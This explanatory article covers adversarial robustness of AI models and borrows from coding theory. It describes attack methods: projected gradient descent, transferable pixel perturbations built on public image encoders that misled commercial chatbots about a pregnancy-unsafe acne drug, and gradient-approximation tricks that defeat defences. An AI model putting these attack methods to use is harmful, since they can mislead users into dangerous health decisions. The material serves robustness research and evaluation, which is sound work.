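# Recovering intended outputs from perturbed inputs to AI systems

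## What a perturbed input is and what recovery means

A perturbed input is one that differs from the input an AI system's user or designer intended. For example, a camera may add noise, a typist may leave out a letter, or an attacker may alter a picture by amounts that people barely notice. Recovery means using the perturbed input to produce the output that is correct for the intended one. Most research on the problem belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Part of the theory comes from error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to send messages over unreliable lines.

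Roaccutane, a medicine for severe acne, is unsafe in pregnancy because it is associated with major birth defects and miscarriage. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered the pixels in a photograph of Roaccutane so that vision models would mistake it for Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. They asked ChatGPT 5.4 whether one can take the product while pregnant, and it answered that this is generally safe. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, also declared the medicine safe in each of five repeated queries. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave a warning. A person would still see Roaccutane in the altered photograph, so a model should answer no.

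### The intended output and who decides it

The original input is x (in this example, the untouched photograph and the question), and the input the model receives is x'. The perturbation is the difference between them. Images are lists of numbers, so for them the perturbation is δ = x' − x. The intended output y is the correct output for x, and a model f recovers it when f(x') = y. The model doesn't need to reconstruct x to do this. For example, it can answer "no" without producing a clean copy of the photograph.

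Defining the intended output for an input x requires a reference for what is correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) defines this reference as a labelling oracle O, a function that gives every input its true label or marks it as impossible to label. The intended output is then y = O(x). In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, a group of people served as the oracle, and the researchers accepted that a digit's label had changed only if more than 70% of the group agreed on the new one.

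For typed questions, the reference is usually a gold answer, the answer a test's makers recorded as correct. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change of wording as harmless if it preserves the gold answer and all the information needed to reach it. They had a language model check samples of every kind of change, and three expert annotators checked the riskier kinds, such as typing errors and merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

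Open-ended answers are harder to score because many wordings can be equally right, so the reference has to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. In one of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the answers. The reported success rate then includes any mistakes the judge makes.

Recovery also requires the output to be correct, not just consistent. A model that labels Roaccutane safe in both the clean and the altered photograph is consistent but wrong both times. However, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers count any change of output as a successful attack, whether or not the first output was correct.

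No system can recover from every possible change, since an attacker could replace the photograph with a different one. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify its perturbation set, meaning all the changed inputs it covers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual choice, a set small enough that every input in it keeps the true label of the original. It is an assumption about the task that small changes preserve the label, and some modest perturbations do change it.

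### Measuring the size of a change

Most perturbation sets consist of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. For example, an original image of three grey pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), could be x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.80), and its perturbed version x' = (0.23, 0.50, 0.84).

- ℓ0 distance is the number of changed coordinates. Two of the three pixels differ, so it is 2.
- ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the change: √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
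- ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, here 0.04.
- Edit distance applies to text. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. From "Can I take this while pregnant?" to "Can I take ths while pergnant?" it is 3: one deletion in "this" and two substitutions in "pregnant".

Counting changed positions, as ℓ0 does, works badly for text. One missing letter shifts every later letter one place to the left, so nearly all of those positions count as changed.

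Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the distance used. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Switching a single colour value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller ℓ2 distance, 1, but an ℓ∞ distance about 32 times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three ℓ distances and acknowledge that none of them perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

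The public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Even these small limits permit an enormous number of versions of each picture. Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value take up to 17 levels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and therefore up to 17^3072 permitted versions, roughly 10^3780, which is too many to test one by one.

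The Roaccutane photograph lies outside these limits. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 for most of their attacks but needed 32/255 for this one, because pictures with prominent printed text were harder to disguise. A guarantee at 8/255 would therefore not have covered it.

### Natural and adversarial perturbations

A natural perturbation is a change that nobody made to cause an error, such as a typo, blur or sensor noise. The effect can be modest. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 2%. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chose to make the system give a wrong output. The altered photograph of Roaccutane is an example, though the same pixel values would count as natural if a faulty camera had produced them.

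Natural and adversarial perturbations require different measurements. For natural perturbations, researchers usually draw many changed inputs and compute the fraction of correct outputs. For adversarial ones, they need the worst case, since an attacker needs only one bad input in the perturbation set. Random sampling is a poor way to measure the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find one immediately.

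How well the search works depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the model's error and how quickly the error rises. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves all pixels a small step in the direction that increases the error and, if the result falls outside the perturbation set, moves it back inside. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most send queries, perhaps only a limited number, and see either the predicted probabilities or just the final answer.

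Keeping a model private gives less protection than this division suggests. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the inside of any of the commercial models. They worked on public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) such that pictures with similar content get similar lists. With encoders e₁, …, eₖ and a picture t of the product they wanted the models to see, they searched for the x' that maximises

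sim(e₁(x'), e₁(t)) + … + sim(eₖ(x'), eₖ(t)), subject to ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The resulting picture also fooled models that had played no part in the search, a property known as transferability. An attacker can probably also try out several pictures through a public interface and keep the best, so the team regards its success rates as lower bounds. Later attacks reach newer models: *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* shows a perturbed panda that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe as a dog, though *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) offers this as an illustration and not as a success rate.

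### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Carlini and colleagues treat it as the core of any evaluation and appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A defence may keep a small secret if the defender can replace it easily and the attacker cannot extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet this condition, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

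Defences that stop existing attacks often fail against attacks designed to beat them. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first, reduced the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then developed three new attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of the images.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences, all from one conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, using only perturbations from the sets the defenders had specified.

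One of their methods shows that an attacker may need only an approximate gradient. Suppose the defence cleans the input with a function g and then classifies g(x), but g has no usable derivative, so gradient descent gets stuck. Cleaning should leave the picture nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker therefore runs the real g when computing the output but treats its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to a misclassified picture.

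Some defenders have claimed robustness only against attackers who do not know a defence is in place. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) argues that such claims are useless in practice, because even a black-box attacker may know that the defence exists and lack only its exact parameters.

### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Researchers would like to know the share of test inputs for which f(x') = y holds for every x' in the perturbation set. Computing this share exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, and for the ℓ distances it is NP-hard even with a single-layer network. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

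Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under the strongest attack tried. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. A successful attack proves that the input can be broken, but a failed attack may just have been too weak, so the measured share is an upper bound on the true one.

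For a given model, test set and perturbation set, this figure can only fall as attacks improve, because counterexamples stay valid and new attacks can only add to them. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported a record of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, up from 73.71%. The RobustBench leaderboard now also lists 73.10% for the same model, from a gradient attack that uses the derivative substitution described above. On 10,000 test images that is 218 more failures, which puts the model below the one it had overtaken. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28%, so a reader comparing robust accuracies has to check which attack produced each number.

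The best figure in the field can still rise when somebody trains a better model, but gains in robustness have come with lower accuracy on unperturbed images. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unperturbed images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.50% on unperturbed images.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of test inputs that a model handles correctly under every allowed perturbation. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the output for a given input stays the same throughout the perturbation set, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model handles correctly and that have such a proof. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ℓ∞ distance 0.4, which means that for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can make the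 output differ from the recorded label. Because this figure rests on proofs, better attacks cannot lower it. It is often far below the true share, especially for models not trained for certification, because an input without a proof may still be safe. Better proof methods can raise it.

### The model as a decoder

Coding theory has studied a similar problem since the mid-twentieth century. A sender transmits a codeword, which is one of a set of permitted strings. A noisy channel changes some of its symbols, and a decoder works out from the received string which codeword was sent. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) applies this to machine learning, treating the clean input as a codeword and the perturbed input as a noisy message. The channel is then the keyboard, camera or attacker, and the decoder is the model. The perturbation set corresponds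 to the errors the decoder should correct, measured by distances between images instead of the number of wrong symbols. The model's task is easier in one respect, because it needs only the right output, which many inputs may share, while a decoder for a code must identify the exact codeword.

Engineers choose codewords that lie far apart, and the minimum distance between them determines how many errors a decoder can always correct. The analogy is weak here because nobody designed photographs of medicines or typed questions to lie far apart, so two inputs with different right answers may differ only slightly.

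## What error-correcting codes guarantee

An error-correcting code guarantees that a receiver can recover a message exactly, provided the number of errors stays within a known limit. The guarantee covers every pattern of errors within that limit, including the most harmful one. A designer of AI systems would like a similar guarantee that the system recovers the intended output from every input in a perturbation set.

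The relay computers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had two or three relay failures a day. The machines detected the failures but then abandoned the calculation, and at night and on weekends nobody was there to restart it. Richard Hamming, who worked there, therefore looked for codes that would let a machine locate and correct errors (*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, 1950).

### Minimum distance and the unique decoding radius

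All codewords of a code have the same length n. The Hamming distance D(u, v) between two strings u and v is the number of positions in which they differ, which is the ℓ0 distance applied to strings. The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords.

Suppose a sender transmits the codeword c and the channel changes at most t symbols, where t is (d − 1)/2 rounded down. The receiver gets a string y with D(c, y) ≤ t and picks the codeword nearest to y, which is provably c.

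1. Any other codeword c' satisfies D(c, c') ≥ d, by the definition of d.
2. Going from c to c' by way of y can't be shorter than going directly, so D(c, y) + D(y, c') ≥ d.
3. The first term is at most t, so D(y, c') ≥ d − t. Since d is at least 2t + 1, this means D(y, c') ≥ t + 1.

So c differs from y in at most t positions, and every other codeword differs from y in at least t + 1. The ball of radius t around a codeword contains all strings that differ from it in at most t positions. No two of these balls overlap, so y lies in only the ball around c.

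No decoder can guarantee to correct more than t errors. If two codewords differ in exactly d positions, changing the first to match the second in t + 1 of those positions gives a string at least as close to the second as to the first. Either codeword could have produced this string with at most t + 1 errors, so any decoder gets at least one of the two cases wrong. The number t is therefore the unique decoding radius of the code.

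Detecting errors is easier than correcting them. It takes at least d changes to turn one codeword into another, so a string received with 1 to d − 1 errors is not a codeword. The receiver notices this and can ask the sender to repeat the message, which is how the internet handles most corrupted data. Some classifiers similarly reject a suspicious input instead of correcting it.

An erasure is an error at a known position, such as a symbol that arrives as a blank. A code whose codewords all differ from each other in at least d positions can fill in up to d − 1 erasures. After that many erasures, any two codewords still differ in at least one remaining position, so only one codeword can match the symbols that arrived.

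*Essential Coding Theory* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2026) also shows that a decoder can correct a mixture of e errors and s erasures whenever 2e + s < d. Deleting the s erased positions from every codeword leaves codewords that still differ in at least d − s positions, which is enough to correct e errors if 2e < d − s. An error uses up twice as much distance as an erasure because the decoder must also locate it.

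The designer can choose whether to use a code's minimum distance to correct errors, detect them, or both. Hamming lists three options for a code with d = 5: correcting two errors, correcting one while detecting up to three, or detecting four without correcting any.

### The Hamming (7,4) code

Hamming's best-known code turns four data bits into a seven-bit codeword. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit covers four positions, including its own, and the sender sets it so that those positions contain an even number of 1s.

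To send the number 12, which is 1100 in binary, the sender writes 1, 1, 0, 0 into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Positions 3, 5 and 7 already contain two 1s, so position 1 becomes 0. The same procedure puts a 1 in positions 2 and 4, so the codeword is 0111100.

The receiver repeats the checks and adds up the numbers of those that fail, which gives the position of the error. For example, position 5 belongs only to checks 1 and 4, so a flip there makes exactly those two fail, and 1 + 4 = 5. If no check fails, the receiver accepts the word as it is.

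| Check | Positions covered | Position 5 flipped: 0111000 | Positions 5 and 6 flipped: 0111010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | fails | fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | holds | fails |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | fails | holds |
| Sum of failed checks | | 5 | 3 |

With one flip, the receiver changes position 5 back and recovers 0111100. With two flips, the sum points to position 3, where the bit was correct. The receiver changes that bit and gets 0101010, the codeword for 2. All three checks hold, so the receiver cannot tell that the sender meant 12.

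Every pair of flips leads to a wrong answer in this way. The code has 16 codewords and a minimum distance of 3, so t = 1. The ball of radius 1 around a codeword contains 8 strings, which are the codeword and the seven strings that differ from it in one position. The 16 balls don't overlap, so together they contain 16 × 8 = 128 = 2⁷ strings, which is every seven-bit string. A string with two flips is outside the ball of the codeword sent, so it must be in the ball of another one. Coding theorists call such a code perfect, although it leaves no strings outside the balls to show that more than one bit has flipped.

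Hamming's remedy is an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even, which raises the minimum distance to 4. For 0111100, the extra bit is 0. After flips in positions 5 and 6, the number of 1s is still even but checks 1 and 2 fail, a combination that a single flip cannot cause. The receiver can therefore detect that at least two bits are wrong, but it cannot tell which ones. Three flips would look like one, and the receiver would change a bit that was right.

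### What redundancy costs

The rate of a code is R = k/n, where k is the number of data bits and n is the number of bits sent. The simplest code with minimum distance d = 3 sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. Its rate is 1/3. The Hamming (7,4) code has the same minimum distance and a rate of 4/7.

The argument about balls also limits how good any code can be. If a binary code has 2^k codewords and corrects t errors, its balls of radius t must fit into the space of 2^n strings without overlapping:

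2^k × (1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, t)) ≤ 2^n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. This is the sphere-packing bound, or Hamming bound. For seven bits and t = 1 it gives k ≤ 4, so no code can do better than Hamming's at that length. For four data bits it requires at least 7 bits to correct one error, 10 to correct two and 13 to correct three.

Codes cannot always reach the bound. For seven bits and d = 5, each ball contains 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 strings, and 128/29 is about 4.4, so the bound allows up to four codewords, but Hamming found by trial and error that only two fit.

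Longer Hamming codes use a smaller proportion of check bits, but they still correct only one error per block, and a longer block is more likely to contain several. A Hamming code with 1,023-bit blocks has 10 check bits per block, so its rate is 0.99. Suppose the channel flips each bit with probability 1/1,000. One such block carries 1,013 data bits and has about a 27% chance of containing two or more errors, which the code can't correct. Sending the same data in 254 blocks of the (7,4) code takes 1,778 bits, but the chance that at least one block contains two or more errors is only about 0.5%.

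### Random and worst-case errors

The random channel flips an average of 1.8 of the 1,778 bits in those 254 blocks. The flips usually fall in different blocks, so the message is decoded correctly 99.5% of the time. An adversary with two flips can put both in the same block and cause a wrong answer every time.

Coding theory has separate models for worst-case and random errors. Hamming's model allows any pattern of errors up to a fixed number, as if an adversary had chosen it. In Claude Shannon's model, the channel flips each bit independently with a known probability p. Guruswami and colleagues describe these as two extremes. In Hamming's model, the designer knows only the maximum number of errors, while Shannon's model assumes complete knowledge of how errors arise. Real channels often lie in between.

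The number of errors a decoder is guaranteed to correct depends on which error patterns are assumed possible. For example, a code can send each of four data bits three times in a row and decode each by majority vote. If errors can fall anywhere, it is guaranteed to correct only one, because two flips in the same group of three change the majority. Guruswami and colleagues then suppose that no three neighbouring bits contain more than one error. Under that assumption, majority voting corrects every possible error pattern, including those with four errors.

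Shannon proved that for random flips there is a sharp limit on the rate, called the capacity. For this channel it is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For any rate below a channel's capacity, there are codes whose chance of a decoding error shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability p = 0.11, the binary entropy H(p) is about 0.50, so the capacity, 1 − H(p), is also about 0.50 data bits per transmitted bit. Sending 1,000 data bits reliably then takes about 2,000 transmitted bits.

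For worst-case errors, the best general guarantee for binary codes is the Gilbert-Varshamov bound. Its proof builds a code greedily, starting with any n-bit string and adding strings that differ from all the chosen ones in at least d positions. When no more can be added, every string lies within distance d − 1 of some codeword, because otherwise it could still be added. The balls of radius d − 1 around the codewords therefore cover the whole space, so the number of codewords is at least 2^n divided by the size of one ball. For n = 7 and d = 3, this guarantees at least 5 codewords (128/29, rounded up), far fewer than the 16 in Hamming's code.

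To correct any pattern of flips in up to 11% of positions, a long code needs any two codewords to differ in more than 22% of positions. The greedy argument shows that such codes exist with a rate of 1 − H(0.22), or about 0.24. At that rate, sending 1,000 data bits takes about 4,200 bits, roughly twice as many as for random flips.

This gap could be smaller than it looks, because 0.24 is the rate mathematicians can prove is achievable, and higher rates may be possible. The sphere-packing bound allows rates up to 0.50 for the same task, although tighter upper bounds exist. Edgar Gilbert published the lower bound that gives 0.24 in 1952, and *Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear Codes and Quantum Codes* (2026) calls improving it notoriously difficult. For blocks of n bits, *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026)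 multiplies the guaranteed number of codewords by a factor proportional to n. This adds only about log₂ n data bits per block, so the rate hardly changes for long blocks.

At higher error rates the two models certainly differ. Correcting any pattern of flips in a quarter of the positions requires codewords that differ from each other in more than half of their positions, and the Plotkin bound shows that the rate of such binary codes falls to zero as they get longer. If the flips are random, the capacity at p = 0.25 is still about 0.19.

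Random flips do less damage than adversarial flips because they rarely push a codeword towards any particular other codeword. Suppose two codewords of 1,000 bits differ in 220 positions. An adversary who flips 110 of those positions leaves the received string halfway between the two codewords. If 110 flips fall at random, only about 24 hit positions where the codewords differ. The received string is then 110 positions from the codeword sent and about 282 from the other. A code designed for random flips can therefore place some codewords closer together and fit more in.

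### List decoding

In the 1950s, Peter Elias and John Wozencraft proposed list decoding, which handles more worst-case errors by letting the decoder return a short list of codewords instead of one. A code is (α, L)-list decodable if, for every received string, at most L codewords differ from it in no more than a fraction α of the positions.

In the failed example above, the receiver got 0111010 and decoded it as 2, though the sender meant 12. A list decoder that looks for all codewords that differ from 0111010 in at most two positions finds four, which stand for 2, 10, 11 and 12. The right answer is on the list, but the receiver cannot identify it from the code alone. A receiver who knows from another source that the number is a multiple of four can rule out the other three.

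The gain is largest for codes with a large symbol alphabet, such as Reed–Solomon codes. In a Reed–Solomon code, the sender treats k data symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial and transmits its values at n points. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree at no more than k − 1 points, so the minimum distance is n − k + 1. By the Singleton bound, no code with the same n and k can have a larger minimum distance. Unique decoding therefore needs two redundant symbols for every error it corrects.

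A decoder that returns a list of up to L codewords can correct at most a fraction L/(L + 1) × (1 − R) of errors, where R is the code's rate (Kumar and Ron-Zewi, 2026, *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes*). At a rate of 1/2, this is 25% for a single answer, 33% for a list of two and 45% for a list of nine, and it approaches 50% as the list grows. *Error Correction Up to the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Guruswami and Rudra) surveys codes that come close to this limit with efficient decoders. These codes need slightly more than 20% redundant symbols to handle worst-case errors in 20% of the symbols, while unique decoding needs 40%.

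List decoding also handles both random and adversarial errors. When the errors are random, the list usually contains a single codeword, so the receiver gets a definite answer. The list may contain several codewords if an adversary chose the errors, but the receiver then at least knows that the message is ambiguous.

For a long time, efficient list decoders for Reed–Solomon codes could handle an error fraction of only up to 1 − √R, where R is the code's rate (about 29% when R = 1/2). According to a note added to *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2025), work from 2026 gets close to 1 − R for many of these codes.

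### Part random, part adversarial

Brakensiek and colleagues propose an error model that lies between Hamming's and Shannon's. Out of at most e errors, an adversary chooses the wrong symbols in up to e₀ positions. The channel replaces the symbols in the remaining error positions with uniformly random ones. The adversary can also choose where these random errors fall, but not their values.

They show that a unique answer is possible in general only if

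e₀ + e ≤ n − k.

A code with 100 symbols, 50 of them data, has n − k = 50. If the adversary chooses all the errors, e₀ equals e and the limit is 25 errors. If the adversary chooses 10 errors, the code can tolerate another 30 random ones, for a total of 40. With no adversary, the limit approaches 50. Above the limit, the adversary can arrange the errors so that at least two codewords remain possible, whatever random symbols the channel inserts.

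By the formula, correcting an adversarial error takes two redundant symbols and correcting a random error takes one. A Reed–Solomon code needs the same numbers for errors and erasures respectively: with e errors and s erasures, the condition 2e + s < d becomes 2e + s ≤ n − k. In a large alphabet, a random symbol is very unlikely to agree with any particular wrong codeword, so it does little more harm than an erasure.

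The result is weaker than Hamming's guarantee because it requires a large alphabet and decoding succeeds with high probability over the random symbols, not always. For three families of codes related to Reed–Solomon codes, Brakensiek and colleagues also give decoders that match or nearly match the limit for most mixtures of errors. The decoders' running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the code.

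### The premises of the guarantee

Hamming's guarantee depends on a known codebook, codewords that lie far apart, a limit on the errors, and a decoder that finds the nearest codeword. Any of these conditions can fail for inputs to AI systems.

Sender and receiver agree on a list of valid codewords in advance, so the receiver can tell a codeword from a corrupted string. No such list exists for all proper photographs or all sensible questions. A model has only examples of them, so it may be unclear whether an unusual input is corrupted or just rare.

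The distances between codewords come from the code's design. Ordinary language has some redundancy, which is why people can read through typing errors, but Guruswami and colleagues note that English is a terrible error-correcting code. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ in one letter. If both count as codewords, the minimum distance is 1 and the unique decoding radius is 0. Some designers assign well-separated codewords to a classifier's labels, but this doesn't change the distances between its inputs.

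Every code has a limit on the number of errors it can correct, because a channel that can change every symbol can turn any codeword into any other. The limit counts only substitutions, so a single missing bit, like a missing letter in a typed question, can exceed it. When errors exceed the limit, the decoder may give no warning, as when the (7,4) code turned 12 into 2.

Finding the nearest codeword can also be computationally hard. Comparing the received string with every codeword is easy for 16 codewords but infeasible for a code with 100 data bits, which has about 10³⁰. Practical codes have algebraic structure that lets decoders avoid this search. The (7,4) code needs only three parity checks, and an efficient algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes provably corrects every pattern of up to (n − k)/2 errors. There is usually no such proof for a trained model, which can fail even when the perturbation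 is too small to change the true label.

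## How far an input can change before its intended output changes

Some small perturbations change the right answer. If a few extra strokes turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, a system that still answers "3" is wrong. The size of the smallest such change limits how large a perturbation can be before no system, however well trained, can be guaranteed to be right in giving its original answer.

### The smallest change that alters the right answer

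For an input x with true label y and a labelling oracle O, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is a label other than y }.

A perturbation that merely makes x unreadable doesn't count. It has to give x a different right answer.

Suppose a system must classify a single grey pixel as dark (below 0.5) or light (0.5 and above). For x = 0.3, ε*(x) is 0.2, the distance from 0.3 to 0.5. A guarantee that the system answers "dark" after any change of up to 0.1 covers the values from 0.2 to 0.4, which are all dark. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.25 also covers 0.52, which is light. The system receives only the number 0.52, so it can't distinguish a perturbed 0.3, for which the right answer is "dark", from an unperturbed 0.52, for which it is "light".

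A guarantee to recover the output at x is therefore sound only for radii below ε*(x), which varies by input and is 0.05 at x = 0.45. If a guarantee uses one radius for all inputs, that radius must be below the smallest ε*(x) among the inputs it covers. For any two covered inputs with different intended outputs, the radius must also be less than half the distance between them, because otherwise the balls of that radius around them overlap. The same limit applies to codewords in an error-correcting code.

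The same limit applies to text. "Please lock the back door at ten" and "Please unlock the back door at ten" are two character edits apart but ask for opposite actions. "Pleas lock the bak door at ten" is also two edits from the original, but it asks for the same action. A system should ignore the typos but follow the reversed request, so it cannot soundly guarantee that it will recover the intended output for this sentence after every possible pair of edits.

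Counting words instead of letters doesn't solve the problem, because changing "lock" to "unlock" reverses a sentence's meaning but edits only one word. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) describes a one-word edit that a system should ignore, in which deleting a common word such as "just" may get a message past a spam filter even though it is still spam. A system can still handle most typing errors correctly, because a typist is unlikely to write "unlock" by accident, but an adversary can make that change on purpose.

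### Estimating a safe radius from examples

Nobody can compute ε*(x) exactly for photographs, because that would take the oracle's label for every nearby image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how far apart existing examples of different classes lie. It defines a data distribution as r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart.

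For any r-separated distribution, there is provably a classifier that is right on every input and stays right under all perturbations up to r. It picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the received input. This works for the same reason as choosing the nearest codeword, except that ties can occur when the perturbation is exactly r.

Yang and colleagues then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in four standard datasets. The theorem would allow a radius of half that distance.

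| Dataset | Typical attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In all four datasets, the typical attack radius is smaller than half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict, and that robust models lose accuracy because of current training methods.

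However, a finite sample can overstate the safe radius. The smallest distance within a sample can't be less than the smallest distance in the whole population, and adding examples can reduce it but never increase it. For instance, a sample of grey pixels with values 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 has a gap of 0.4 between dark and light, which suggests a safe radius of 0.2 even if 0.45 and 0.52 also occur in the population. A few images can make a large difference. The figure for SVHN leaves out three examples, including an image that appears twice with different labels, which would make the smallest distance zero.

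Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while they measured particular sets of images. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. That is a good reason to expect high robust accuracy on those test sets, but it doesn't show that every image within the radius keeps its label, because an adversary can create images that no dataset contains. MNIST consists of centred, straightened digits, so Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of it might lack many of the altered digits that people can read.

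The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the robust classifier, which depends on every possible member of each class. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that learning a robust linear classifier can require examples very close to the boundary between classes, and that the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the data. A classifier that only has to be accurate can be learned without examples so close to the boundary. Class separation also doesn't reliably predict the best radius for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 at less than a fifth of the radius that separation suggested, and on a two-dimensional dataset at about twice that radius.

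### Changing the digit without changing the output

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to an input that alter the right answer but not the model's output, the reverse of what most attacks look for. They call an input changed this way an invariance-based adversarial example. Finding one within a given radius of an input shows that the radius is too large to assume the right answer stays the same.

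The automated attack doesn't depend on the model under test. To change an 8, it takes training images of other digits and slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them, which normally doesn't change what digit they show. It then selects the version closest to the 8. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it moves each pixel of the 8 towards the selected image by at most ε. Under ℓ0, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries copying different combinations of clusters into the 8. A generative model then scores the results to find the one that looks most like a real digit of the new class. This last step halved the number of changed pixels on average.

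The team ran the attack on 100 random test images for each distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A digit counted as changed if 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Images that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 of 784 pixels) | 55% |
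| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The distance between classes in MNIST suggested that perturbations of up to about 0.37 would not change the digit, but people read more than a fifth of the images automatically perturbed by 0.3 as different digits. The problem is probably worse than these automated results show, because a person using an image editor was far more successful at changing the digit at 0.4.

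The researchers then tested the classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ℓ∞ distance 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at this distance, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters on only 60% (the paper's detailed results give 63%). On the hand-made examples it agreed with the raters on 12%, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. These figures fit the table, since people had changed their answer on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, while the model had hardly changed its answers.

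The proof behind the certificate is correct, but the unchanged output it guarantees is wrong once the digit has changed. An output of "3" doesn't show that the model recovered the intended output, even though the original was a 3. The model would also output "3" if somebody had written the altered digit themselves and meant a 5, and nothing in the image distinguishes these cases.

Training for robustness made the problem worse. Of the automated examples at ℓ∞ 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network matched the new answer on 33%. A network trained on attacked images at this radius matched none, although it kept 92% accuracy under a standard attack of the same size. Even a network trained at radius 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on these examples.

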